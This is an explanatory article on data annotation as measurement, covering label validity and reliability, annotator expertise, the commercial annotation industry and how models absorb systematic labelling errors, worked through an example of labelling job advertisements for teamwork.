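# Who Labels Training Data: Annotator Expertise and the Validity of Labels

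## What does a label measure?

Data annotation is the labelling of text, images, recordings or other data to train or test machine-learning systems. The person or program that assigns the labels is an annotator (some writers say labeller, rater or coder). Some labels record things that anyone can check, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. Many others stand for something that nobody can observe directly, such as how toxic a comment is, how good a chatbot's answer was, or how much skill a job demands. Social scientists call such an unobservable quantity a construct, and they have long struggled to measure constructs. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotation belongs in the same tradition, that an annotator who assigns a label is taking a measurement, and that the label can be wrong in the same ways as other measurements.

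Suppose a research group wants to know which jobs require teamwork and has three million job advertisements, too many to read. It pays people to read five thousand and mark each one "requires teamwork" or "does not", then trains a model on those labels to mark the rest.

The group trains its model by supervised learning. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes the text of a job advertisement, x, and returns a guess, f(x). A training program compares the guess with the annotator's label, y, and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the next guess on a similar advertisement is closer to the label. After many passes through the five thousand examples, the model reproduces the labels fairly well, and the group runs it on advertisements that no annotator has seen. Training reduces the average gap between f(x) and y. It does not use the true answer, t, to whether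 the job requires teamwork, so if y differs from t in some regular way, the model learns that difference too.

### Who makes a label

Several people usually help determine y. Someone picks the categories, someone writes the guidelines (the definitions, rules and examples that annotators work from, which social scientists call a codebook), and someone reads the advertisements and labels them. When annotators disagree, someone may adjudicate, which means settling the case by discussion or by a ruling. Someone also decides how to combine several annotators' answers into the single label used to train the model.

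The choice of categories can matter as much as anything the annotators do. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), a paper on how people construct the reference labels known in machine learning as "ground truth", describes a popular dataset of mushrooms marked edible or poisonous. The labels came from a field guide, and mushrooms of unknown edibility went into the poisonous class. That rule is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but the dataset does not record which mushrooms were unknown, so nobody who trains a model on it can separate "known to be poisonous" from "nobody is sure". In another of the paper's cases, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types reached 74% accuracy. When the investigators grouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types, a new model reached 92%. Which set of categories is right depends on what the map is for. The teamwork project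 makes the same kind of choice when it uses two categories and leaves out "cannot tell from the advertisement".

Guidelines settle questions that look clerical, such as whether annotators should judge each sentence or the whole advertisement. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had marked trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her group chose longer stretches of text because annotators agreed more often on them. As a result, a remark that a lawyer made three times in one exchange counted only once, although repetition may be what sways a jury. Combining answers also loses information. If two annotators say that a job requires teamwork and one says that it does not, a majority rule records only a yes. Several interviewees believed that some of their items were ambiguous, but gave each a single label because the next stage of the project needed one.

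In a small academic project, the same people may do most of this. Nine of the ten researchers in that interview study had both managed annotation and done it. In large projects, different people fill these roles. Högberg and colleagues recount that for ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries judged whether images contained a concept that somebody else had chosen. In a commercial version of the teamwork project, a labour economist might choose the categories, a project manager write the guidelines, online workers label the advertisements, a senior worker adjudicate, and an engineer write the code that takes the majority label. The economist may never have read a nursing advertisement, and the engineer may never have seen the definition of teamwork.

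### From a concept to a label

The usual account of this process comes from political science, where researchers had been trying to measure things like democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The "systematized concept" is the explicit definition a particular researcher adopts. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth level is the scores themselves. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this approach to machine learning. They argue that researchers there tend to treat a construct and its operationalization (the procedure that turns a definition into something a person can record) as one thing. For instance, a researcher who uses income to stand for socioeconomic status will misjudge the status of an artist with a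 fortune and no salary. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, later applied the four levels to the evaluation of generative AI. Applied to labeling, the levels are the background concept, the defined construct, the operationalization and the label.

The background concept of teamwork is broad. It includes coordinating tasks that depend on one another, getting along with colleagues, covering for someone who is ill, and belonging to a unit that the organisation calls a team. The research group has to choose among these meanings, and might decide that a job requires teamwork if the worker cannot do its main tasks without continuing coordination with co-workers. This definition is usable but contestable, because it leaves out the pleasant, helpful colleague whom many employers have in mind when they write "team player". Adcock and Collier would treat an objection to that omission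 as a dispute over the concept, separate from the question of whether the labels fit the chosen definition.

Many machine-learning projects don't choose a precise definition of what they want labeled. Wallach and colleagues discuss two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which define a stereotype only in general terms. The crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) had to rely on their own understandings, which could conflict, for example on whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. Annotators asked only "Does this job require teamwork?" would also have to supply their own definitions, and nobody would know which definition each had used.

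Operationalization can fail even when the definition is good. Suppose annotators must answer yes whenever a job advertisement contains the word "team". "Join our fast-growing team!" then counts as a teamwork requirement, though many employers use the phrase, and an advertisement for an operating-theatre nurse who will "work closely with surgeons and anaesthetists" does not count. If a programmer strips the formatting from the web page, annotators may also be unable to see which lines stood under "Requirements" and which under "About us". The design of the labelling task affects the labels too. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, report an experiment with five designs of the same task, in which the share of items that annotators marked as offensive ranged from 52% to 59%, and the share they marked as hate speech from 27% to 34%.

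Another gap would remain however the guidelines were worded, because the construct concerns the job and the annotator sees only an advertisement for it. An employer may leave out teamwork, for example, because everyone in the trade takes it for granted.

At the last step, where annotators apply the procedure to real advertisements, Harvey and colleagues separate five sources of trouble, and all five turn up in the teamwork project:

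- Error: a tired annotator skims for keywords and ignores the instructions.
- Ambiguity: the guidelines contain no rule for "team player", so annotators guess.
- Impossibility: the whole advertisement reads "Driver wanted, call this number", and no reader could tell.
- Subjectivity: annotators hold different views of how much cooperation amounts to a requirement.
- Identity: the project wanted the judgment of people who hire nurses, and somebody else answered.

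These cases look alike from the outside, since each produces a label that somebody thinks is wrong, but they need different remedies. Retraining the annotators may stop the skimming, though it does not help with the driver's advertisement.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeating a measurement gives the same result. Most teams check it by having different annotators label the same items and calculating an agreement coefficient. They can also have the same annotator label the items again some weeks later, but this is very rarely done. Harvey and colleagues cite a count by Abercrombie and colleagues, who found this second check in 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research. Jacobs and Wallach retell a glaring case of unreliability, in which a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored a New York teacher with 26 years' experience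 at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

Validity is the degree to which labels measure the construct they are supposed to measure. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* illustrates the difference between reliability and validity with a bathroom scale. Averaging ten readings gives a more reliable figure, but it doesn't make the scale a valid measure of height, even though taller people tend to weigh more. The rule about the word "team" has the same problem. Any two careful annotators will apply it identically, today and next month, but they will largely be recording the house style of recruiters.

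Suppose annotators score teamwork from 0 to 100, and each score is y = t + e, where t is the true value and e is the error in that annotator's judgment. If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many scores approaches t, so hiring more annotators solves the problem. Jacobs and Wallach write the same equation for height measured with a ruler, then consider heights reported on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging does not remove those errors, and it would not remove the error in teamwork scores if every annotator gave credit for "join our team".

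Methodologists disagree about whether an unreliable measure can be valid. Some hold that scores are valid in a sense if they are right on average, even if they scatter widely. Others hold that validity also requires the absence of random error. Adcock and Collier describe both views and decline to choose between them. The stricter view seems more useful for training data, at least when each advertisement gets only one label, because there are no other labels to average it with.

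The research group has no answer key for checking whether its labels are valid. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with personality tests. Until the 1950s, they mostly judged a test by its correlation with some outside criterion. That works for an employer who wants to predict output and cares little what the test measures, but not for anxiety, which has no generally accepted criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the alternative, which had grown out of a committee of the American Psychological Association, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. In their worked example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam, 0.45 with their fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims. No single correlation proves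 what the test measures, but together they fit what a theory of anxiety predicts and count against the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl were also wary of treating an expert's judgment as the criterion. They imagine a psychologist who checks a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient had straightened a desk blotter. The test might be just as good a sample of the trait as that act was. Annotation teams are in the psychologist's position whenever they check ordinary labels against gold labels, which they treat as correct, usually because experts made them.

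Later writers divided the evidence into kinds, and each kind puts a different question to the teamwork labels.

- Content validity: do the labels cover everything in the definition and nothing outside it? A question about meetings alone would miss two care workers lifting a patient.
- Convergent validity: do they agree with a separate, trusted measure of the same construct, such as a survey in which workers report how far they depend on colleagues?
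- Discriminant validity: do they stay clear of other things, such as the friendliness of the advertisement's tone or the amount of contact with customers?
- Predictive validity: do they forecast something related that played no part in the labelling, such as whether interviewers for the job ask about working with others?

Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced convergent and discriminant validation in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They placed reliability and validity at two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Agreement between two annotators with the same guidelines is therefore very close to the reliability end. Campbell and Fiske also showed that a measure can be invalid because it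 correlates too highly with measures of other traits. Parts of a well-known test of social intelligence correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, generally less than they did with parts of a test of ordinary mental alertness, so there was little sign that the test measured a separate trait. Labels for teamwork, which is similar to social intelligence, could have the same problem. An annotator who likes the sound of an employer may rate the job high on teamwork, communication and initiative all together.

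Predictive validity is easy to confuse with a model's accuracy. Some of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed considered labels valid if a model trained on them predicted well. But if the model is tested on more labels from the same annotators, high accuracy shows only that the labels follow a learnable pattern, which can be as simple as whether a text contains the word "team". Jacobs and Wallach therefore distinguish the two. They add that validity is a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues add that it has to be examined again in each new setting. For example, labels good enough for a national count of teamwork jobs may not be good enough for rejecting an applicant.

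### Two kinds of knowledge

An annotator may need two kinds of knowledge. Subject knowledge is knowledge of the thing being labeled, such as a nurse's knowledge of nursing. Construct knowledge is knowledge of the concept that the label measures and of how to apply its definition. For example, a trained job analyst knows what "requires teamwork" covers and what it excludes. An annotator may have either kind of knowledge, both or neither.

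A theatre nurse reading an advertisement for her own job knows that the work takes a team, even if the text doesn't mention it. But she may mark it "requires teamwork" because the staff on her ward are kind to each other, which the definition excludes. The job analyst would not make that mistake, but might take a short advertisement for a scaffolder at face value and miss that the work needs a crew. A nurse who has trained on the guidelines has both job knowledge and construct knowledge (an understanding of what the label means) for nursing advertisements, but only construct knowledge for scaffolding ones. An online worker who gets a one-line question and has no experience of either trade may have neither.

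Wallach and colleagues encounter the same division when they ask who should label text that demeans social groups. Sociolinguists can identify the linguistic patterns in the definition, members of the groups have experience of being targeted, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. Even scientists can have subject knowledge without construct knowledge. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of Martian craters that counted an impact as "fresh" only if an earlier image showed the same spot without the crater. A planetary geologist who had not read that rule could correctly judge a sharp crater to be recent, but wrongly label it "fresh" when no such image existed.

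Guidelines can convey much of the construct knowledge, because a definition and twenty worked examples fit on a few pages. Subject knowledge is harder to write down. The teamwork project could add a note that theatre nurses and scaffolders work in crews, but its three million advertisements cover hundreds of other occupations, and whoever writes the notes would have to know about all of them.

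## Who labels training data, and who counts as an expert?

University researchers have often had undergraduates label their data. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes how crowdworkers took over much of this work once platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk appeared. Volunteers also label data under scientists' direction on Zooniverse, a citizen-science site.

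In research on natural language processing (NLP), crowdworkers' share of labelling has since fallen. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recorded who did the labelling in 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025.

| Who did the labelling | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Another named group, such as students, experts or hired assistants | 32.2% | 53.1% |
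| The paper's authors | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| A mixture of groups | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Not stated | 13.1% | 8.3% |

The number of crowdsourced tasks rose from 358 in the earlier period to 476 in the later one, but the other groups grew faster, as the total number of tasks more than doubled. The largest category includes both hired students and practising lawyers, so a separate count of expertise is more direct evidence of a change in who does the work. Annotators with specialised knowledge did 19% of tasks in the earlier period and 37% in the later one.

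### The annotation industry

Companies that build chatbots often buy their data from firms that recruit and manage annotators, two of the best known being Scale AI and Surge AI. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 annotators for a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine, which appeared in Chinese on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). He writes that in the early years of chatbots, thousands of people at these firms wrote things a helpful assistant might say and scored models' answers.

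Around early 2025, people in the industry began to worry that this method was reaching its limits. Models trained on such scores sounded clever but were not reliable enough for much real work. Software was the exception, because a computer can automatically check whether a program runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. Dzieza reports that AI companies set out to create one by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work in their fields looks like.

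Mercor grew quickly because of this demand. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched engineers abroad with technology companies. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data. According to Contrary Research, the company made supplying them its main business in 2024 and 2025. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among Mercor's competitors.

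The size of this workforce is hard to state because the firms count different things. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a combined total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with bachelor's, master's or doctoral degrees, but that figure may include many who rarely work. Surge AI advertises the quality of its workers rather than their number, citing lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court and musicians with platinum records.

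Advertised pay varies widely. Mercor has paid poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with the company's chief executive. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* reports a higher rate, but that is the maximum in a job listing, and possibly nobody has earned it. At the low end, a recruiter offered copywriters $45 an hour and up. The New York Times figures work out at about $133 per contractor per day, less than the $150 Mercor has paid poets for an hour, but many contractors probably work only part of a day because projects start and stop without warning. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, pay fell, time limits shrank and requirements grew.

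Annotators do much more than attach labels. On one Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a rubric (a list of criteria that a good answer must meet). Other contractors grade the rubrics, or use them to grade a chatbot's answers. In projects that Mercor calls "world-building", lawyers, consultants or bankers act out the work of a real team. In one scenario, a fictional mining company is deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. The team produces a hundred or more emails, spreadsheets and presentations, and a second team uses them to write problems that a model cannot solve. Other work is more routine. A former online tutor played one-minute conversations at a tenth of their normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each speaker started and stopped. A video editor quoted by Futurism spent six months captioning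 and rating clips.

Many of these professionals now write both y, from the equation in the previous section, and the standard someone else will use to judge whether a model's answer is close enough to y. A mistaken idea of good work can therefore enter the training data through both.

### How firms choose professionals

One of the workers Dzieza interviewed, whom he calls Katya, had been a freelance journalist and then a content marketer, until AI automated much of that work. Her application to Mercor began with a webcam interview with Melvin, an AI program with a man's voice, which asked specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later she received an offer, conditional on signing a contract, passing a background check and installing monitoring software on her computer. Mercor also asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screens and show their work, according to The Lowdown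 Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026).

These steps mostly test subject knowledge. A CV and a background check help establish that applicants have held the jobs they claim, and an interview can show whether they talk about those jobs as an insider would. Mercor's founders built its original AI interviewer, which Contrary Research describes as a 20-minute structured assessment, in 2023, when the company was still finding staff for employers. Such an interview may predict who will be a good engineer, but it is weaker evidence that the engineer will apply someone else's definition consistently to five hundred chatbot answers, which requires construct knowledge.

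A qualification test comes closer to checking that. Applicants label some sample items, and the project hires those who do it well. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haber and colleagues as an example of thorough reporting. Haber's team hired 14 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork to identify online attacks in 15,000 comments, screened all of them with sample questions, and then trained them. Even so, all three people who labelled each comment agreed on whether it was an attack only 49% of the time. Evidently, people who pass a test on sample questions can still often disagree about harder cases.

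Researchers who use crowdwork platforms often take the cheaper option of screening workers by the share of their past tasks that clients accepted, typically requiring at least 95%. A high rate shows that a worker satisfied earlier clients, but those clients' tasks may have had nothing in common with the new one.

Selection also matters less if people then work outside the field a firm selected them for. Katya's first project, on which she wrote sample questions and ideal answers, stopped two days after she joined. Mercor then offered her work grading conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The introductory meeting took place 45 minutes after she signed. Her CV was decent evidence that she could judge marketing copy, but not that she could tell which replies help a Vietnamese learner, as an experienced language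 teacher might. Workers have reason to accept such offers because other work is hard to find. Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, found in August 2025 that its listings had fallen by more than 16% in a year while applications per job had risen by 26%.

After hiring contractors, firms mainly monitor their time. Mercor's contractors install Insightful, a program that records their working hours to the second and prompts them to confirm they are still working if they stop typing for a few minutes. Mercor can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. According to The Lowdown Blog, Mercor says the software ensures that contractors work during the hours they bill and do not use AI to do the job. But such a program can barely distinguish a person who pauses to think about a difficult case from one who has left the room. One television writer told Dzieza that he switched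 the timer off while reading instructions, to appear faster, and then worked unpaid when he ran over the limit.

Time pressure can also defeat the purpose of selecting experts. A retail specialist's job was to invent requests that a model could not fulfil, and her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring, asked two chatbots how to make her request harder for them, and had another rewrite the result to sound more human. Some of the judgment the customer was paying for therefore came from chatbots. Harvey and colleagues would class this as a problem of identity, since the wrong annotator answered. Mercor's spokeswoman has acknowledged that the company caught some contractors doing this, but nobody knows how common it is, because those who disguise it well are not caught.

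Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Contractors usually don't know which company will use their work, and confidentiality agreements forbid them to describe it in more than vague terms. People who train models publicly disclose who labelled the data mainly in academic papers.

### What researchers disclose

Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the main publications of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the leading society for research on language processing. They found 1,995 candidate papers by checking titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation", "crowdworker" and "expert annotation". A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each paper in full and identified 1,603 that described human annotation. It divided these into 2,667 tasks, because one paper may use doctors for one task and students for another. For each task it recorded 26 details, including how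 many annotators took part, whether they received training and whether they were paid.

To check the model, the researchers coded 72 tasks from 41 other papers by hand. Two people coded each task independently and then settled their differences, with a third person deciding where necessary. The model's entries matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, and the two people's initial entries matched each other 79.2% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.61 for the model and 0.59 for the people. The model was therefore about as consistent as a human coder, though the human coders disagreed fairly often.

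| What the authors reported | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How they recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items labelled | 86.0% |
| Guidelines, released in usable form | 34.1% |
| Annotators' proficiency in the language | 24.0% |
| Training of annotators | 18.7% |

Authors usually say where their annotators came from, but seldom how they learned what the labels meant. Without the guidelines or an account of the training, readers cannot tell whether a surprising label reflects the text, the definition or an annotator's own idea of the concept.

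The figure for expertise overstates how often authors reported it, because it also counts tasks that the model judged to need no special knowledge, about 40% of the total. Authors stated a level of expertise for only about 47% of all tasks. The remaining 13.5% might have called for expertise, but the authors did not say whether the annotators had any. Deciding which tasks need no expertise is also difficult. Two human coders chose the same expertise category only 52% of the time (alpha 0.35), and the model did about as well against the settled answers (53%, alpha 0.40). The apparent doubling in the share of specialist annotators depends on the same categories, so its exact size is somewhat uncertain. The instructions to the model also counted NLP researchers as highly expert when they annotated linguistic features, so some of the "experts" may be the authors' colleagues.

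The search method probably makes the field's annotation practices look better than they are, because authors who mention annotation in a title or abstract are likely to care about it more than those who leave it to an appendix. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their collection with a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same venues and years, of which 1,085 contained human annotation. The significant differences ran in both directions and averaged 5.2 percentage points, though a few reached 16 or 18. Errors of that size would not erase the broad contrast between recruitment at 90% and training at 19%, but they might erase a difference of a few points between two years or two topics.

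Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that annotators may have been trained even if a paper doesn't mention it. Some researchers surely trained their annotators and left this out for lack of space. The audit also covers academic research on language, so it cannot show how Mercor or Surge AI prepares the people who produce data for commercial chatbots.

Reporting improved over the period. Authors released usable guidelines for 20% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 40% in 2022–2025, and reported annotator training for 13% and then 21%. In 2022 the association introduced a checklist that asks authors about such details, but the researchers found no clear jump afterwards, and overall reporting rose more slowly than it had before. Authors also disclosed less when they used people to evaluate a model's output than when they used them to build a dataset. This gap matters because those evaluations often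 support a paper's main claim that its model works.

Earlier studies found larger gaps in other fields. In 2020 Geiger led a study of papers that trained models on Twitter posts. Of those that made new human labels, about 75% gave some information about the labellers, and none reported how much crowdworkers were paid. The 2021 study widened the search to all disciplines. Six undergraduates and a team leader read 200 randomly chosen machine-learning papers from 2013 to 2018, with at least four of them labelling each paper. They found 45 papers that involved new human labelling. Of these, 19 (42%) did not report who did the labelling, and 38 (84%) gave no details of the labellers' training.

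The difference between that 42% and the later audit's 10% for unstated recruitment is weak evidence that researchers became much more open. Geiger and colleagues drew a small random sample from medicine, ecology, linguistics and many other fields, while the later audit selected papers that highlight their annotation, in a field with long experience of it. The change within the audit, from 13% unstated to 8%, is better evidence of a trend, but it is much smaller. Authors gave details of training at similar rates in the two studies, for 16% of the papers in one and 19% of the tasks in the other.

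### What "expert" means

Even authors who say that experts labelled their data may not say what made them experts. For *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) searched the titles in a large computer science bibliography for phrases such as "domain expert" and "human expert", and read the 112 papers that described building a machine-learning system. In 51 of them, the authors gave no explicit criterion for calling someone an expert or a non-expert, and in 29 of these, Díaz and Smith could not infer one from details of the study. Because they searched only titles, their collection is not a fair sample of the field, though authors who put "expert" in a title ought to be the most likely to define it.

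When papers stated or implied a criterion for expertise, it was usually formal education or a certificate (30 papers), a profession (31) or time spent doing the work (20), and some papers used more than one. The standards varied widely. One team used board-certified dermatologists, and another wanted engineers with more than ten years' experience maintaining machines. A third team's "experts in biology", who tested its system, were three graduate students and an undergraduate. In a project on robot arms, people qualified as experts because they could pick up and hold objects.

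Commercial recruiters use the word "expert" at least as loosely. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science journalist John Horgan (2026) quotes an email he received in November 2026 inviting him to join Mercor's network of "Generalist Experts", who write prompts and grade answers for general reasoning. Another recruiter advertised for experts in the humour of North American teenagers and required applicants to explain jokes in clear, logical language, a requirement that describes the work. Scale AI's count of graduates, by comparison, shows that people have degrees, but not whether those degrees are in the subjects they label.

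A credential may also be the wrong thing to look for. Díaz and Smith describe a 2019 study by Patton and colleagues, in which graduate students of social work and members of a local community labelled Twitter posts that might foreshadow violence. Community members had trained the students, who still missed details of gang interactions that the community members recognised. A paper could call either group "domain experts", the students for their education and the community members for their experience of the place, and a reader who saw only that phrase would not know which group had supplied the labels. SkillSpan, a collection of job advertisements with the skills marked, uses the same phrase for its annotators. In the teamwork project, the phrase could mean nurses, recruiters or trained job analysts.

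## What does a model learn when the label stands in for something else?

Training uses only the text and the annotators' labels, so a model can match the labels perfectly and still be wrong about the jobs. How wrong it is depends on the kind of mistakes the annotators made.

Suppose that 100 advertisements have almost the same wording, and annotators marked 70 of them "requires teamwork". The model can't distinguish these advertisements, so it gives them all about the same output, f. One common training rule counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and penalises the model by the square of the difference between f and the label. The average penalty is then 0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f², which is 0.30 at f = 1, 0.25 at f = 0.5, and reaches its minimum of 0.21 at f = 0.7. The logarithmic penalty used in most modern classifiers has its minimum at the same point.

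With enough examples, a flexible classifier's output approaches the probability that this pool of annotators, using these guidelines, would say yes to an advertisement with that wording. An output of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the job requires teamwork only if annotators say yes to such advertisements as often as the jobs require it.

### Systematic and random error

The earlier equation, y = t + e, put all the error into one term. It helps to split that term in two:

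y = t + b(x) + e

Here b(x) is systematic error, which depends on something in the advertisement, such as the phrase "join our team". The random error, e, does not depend on the text and averages zero.

Suppose annotators score teamwork from 0 to 100, and a large group of similar warehouse jobs has a true score of 40. The phrase "join our team" in the advertisements raises the typical annotator's score by 15 points, and individual scores vary around 55 with a standard deviation of 20. The average of 4 scores has a standard deviation of 10, so a model trained on so few could predict a score near 40 by luck. With 400 scores the standard deviation falls to 1, and the model will almost certainly predict a score near 55. With more data, the random error e averages out and the model learns the bias b(x) more exactly. This happens even if each advertisement gets only one label, because the model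 in effect averages over similar advertisements.

Beck (2023), in *Quality aspects of annotated data*, describes a case in which systematic error probably played a part. Sap and colleagues found that models predicted higher toxicity for statements in African American English than for others. When they asked annotators to consider the writer's dialect and race, the annotators marked fewer statements as toxic. Dialect is visible in the text, so a model can learn to associate it with the label.

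Some label errors come from the annotator rather than the text. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a label into parts due to the item, the annotator and the occasion. In its examples, an annotator without medical expertise twice rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, while another accepts a true claim about Venus one day and rejects it the next. The Venus error is random. The effect of a lasting habit depends on who labels what. When a project assigns advertisements at random to many annotators, one person's leniency and another's strictness largely cancel out. But if one lenient annotator labels all the nursing advertisements, the model cannot distinguish her leniency from a fact about nursing, and her leniency becomes part of b(x).

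Yes-or-no labels complicate this because their errors cannot average zero. If a job requires teamwork, the only possible error is to label it "no". Suppose annotators flip 10% of labels at random, and let p be the share of advertisements with a given wording that truly require teamwork. The model's output then approaches 0.1 + 0.8p, which is above one half exactly when p is. The model therefore makes the same yes-or-no decisions as it would with correct labels, but its probabilities are wrong, since a job with no chance of requiring teamwork gets an output of 0.1. Chew and colleagues cite a related result by Gruber and colleagues, that error-prone labels can bias a model systematically even when the individual errors are unsystematic.

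Random labeling errors can also ruin a model's decisions if they mostly go one way. Suppose annotators randomly miss 60% of the jobs that involve teamwork and never make the opposite mistake. If p is the true probability that a job involves teamwork, the model's predicted probability approaches 0.4p. This is never more than 0.4, so with a cutoff of one half the model answers no for every job.

### A thousand advertisements

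Suppose 300 of 1,000 advertisements are for jobs that require teamwork, and annotators make the systematic error of saying yes to every advertisement that contains the phrase "team player". They say yes to 400 advertisements, but only 200 of those are for jobs that require teamwork.

| | Requires teamwork | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "team player" (labelled yes) | 200 | 200 | 400 |
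| Does not contain it (labelled no) | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A model that copies these annotators perfectly scores 100% on further labels of the same kind. Measured against the construct, its precision (the share of its yes answers that are right) is 200 out of 400, or 50%, and its recall (the share of teamwork jobs it finds) is 200 out of 300, or 67%. Its accuracy is 700 out of 1,000, or 70%, the same as that of a model that answers no to every advertisement.

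Now suppose that the annotators understand teamwork but flip 10% of their labels at random. On average they correctly say yes to 270 teamwork jobs, miss 30, and wrongly say yes to 70 of the others. The flips follow no pattern in the text, so the model cannot predict them in new advertisements. If the text contains enough information and there are enough examples, the model can learn the rule and get nearly every job right. But it will score only about 90% against new labels from the same annotators, because 10% of those labels are wrong.

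The phrase-following annotators made 300 mistakes and the annotators who err at random made only 100, so a fairer comparison would raise the rate of random flips to 30%. The annotators who err at random would then say yes to about 210 of the 300 teamwork jobs and 210 of the 700 others. Their labels would be about as bad as those based on "team player", with a precision of 50%, a recall of 70% and an accuracy of 70%. But a model trained on them can still recover the right rule, because the annotators say yes to 70% of teamwork jobs and only 30% of other jobs.

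| Labels used for training and testing | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Best model's accuracy on new labels | Same model's accuracy against the construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if "team player" appears | 300 | 100% | 70% |
| 10% random flips | 100 | 90% | Up to 100% |
| 30% random flips | 300 | 70% | Up to 100% |

If 30% of the labels are flipped instead of 10%, then by a rough calculation the model needs about nine times as many examples to determine with the same confidence which label a given wording is more likely to get. A large model can also memorise the flipped labels it trains on, which does not improve its answers about new advertisements.

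The usual test compares a model's output with more labels from the same source, and the worst of these three models scores best on it. To discover the problem, the research group would need to judge a random sample of advertisements, including ones the model rejected, by a better method, such as interviewing people who do the jobs. If the group checked only the 400 accepted advertisements, it would find the 200 false alarms but none of the 100 teamwork jobs that the model missed.

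### Learning who wrote an example

When a few people produce most of a dataset, a model can also learn their personal habits. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this on three language datasets for which crowdworkers had written the examples as well as the labels. For MNLI, they read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For the other two, they wrote multiple-choice questions.

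The researchers trained BERT, a leading language model of the time, with and without a code identifying the writer of each example.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without writer's code | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Knowing who wrote a science question should not help anyone answer it, so the gains suggest that writers had habits that correlated with the right answers. The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). A further experiment tested whether the model could identify the five most productive writers of each collection from the text alone. On CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. On MNLI, where the most productive writer had written a much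 smaller share of the examples, the scores were below 0.5.

Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples from writers whose work was not in the training data. For each collection, they held out five different groups of five occasional writers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for every group than on a random split of the same size. Results for the other collections were mixed, and those for CommonsenseQA varied widely from run to run.

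A drop in accuracy could mean only that the new writers set harder questions. To check, the researchers held out each of the most productive writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples into the training data while keeping its total size constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on both question collections, which suggests that difficulty alone did not cause the drop. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI. The researchers suggest that this is because MNLI is larger and its work was spread more evenly among writers, but the experiment did not separate the effects of the two.

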